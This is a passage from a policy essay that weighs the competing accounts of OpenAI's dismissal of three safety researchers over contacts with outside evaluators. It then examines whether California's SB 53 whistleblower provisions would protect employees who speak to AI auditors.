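The researchers believe OpenAI used these concerns as a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but he said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

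OpenAI says it dismissed the three employees for violating "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included working with outside auditors.

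An outsider can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, and it may have legal reasons not to. The researchers have an interest in protecting their reputations, and the company has an interest in showing that its safety staff can speak freely. Both accounts could also be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone else.

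The effect on other employees matters to a regulator whichever account is true. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a stake in saying so, but the fear is plausible. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so her safest course is to tell an auditor as little as possible. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. However, one measure discussed in October would have the developer's own employees watch embedded evaluators at work. If one of those employees sits in on the interviews, the 20% figure may be closer to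 the truth than the 60% one.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing a covered employee for disclosing that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these disclosures. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they disclose, but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

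The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran the virology test is probably covered, but a colleague who wrote scoring code for training may not be, even though she is the best witness on C3. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report a breach of the law to a government agency. It would help the colleague only if she had reason to think the law had been broken, for example because she had read C3 in a published safety case and knew it was false.

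In C4, the engineer thinks the fourth run was a formatting fault, so she has no reason to believe her employer has broken any law and doesn't think to report anything. But an auditor who asked her whether any run had scored above the threshold would quickly get a truthful answer. In C5, an employee may know of a break-in that injured nobody, which the developer often has no duty to report. She would have a clearer case if the developer had publicly claimed there were no serious incidents.

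SB 53 also protects only disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits outside reviewers, so on a plain reading the Act would not have protected Korbak or Balesni for anything they told METR or Greenblatt. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, who are closer to the recipients the Act lists, but a proposal about future designs might not disclose a specific danger or a violation.

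So an engineer who answers an embedded evaluator's questions about the fourth run has to trust her employer not to punish her for it. Legislators could add accredited reviewers to the list. Until they do, a regulator could give little weight to staff interviews unless the developer has promised in writing not to punish anyone for answering a reviewer's questions, and has told its staff about the promise.
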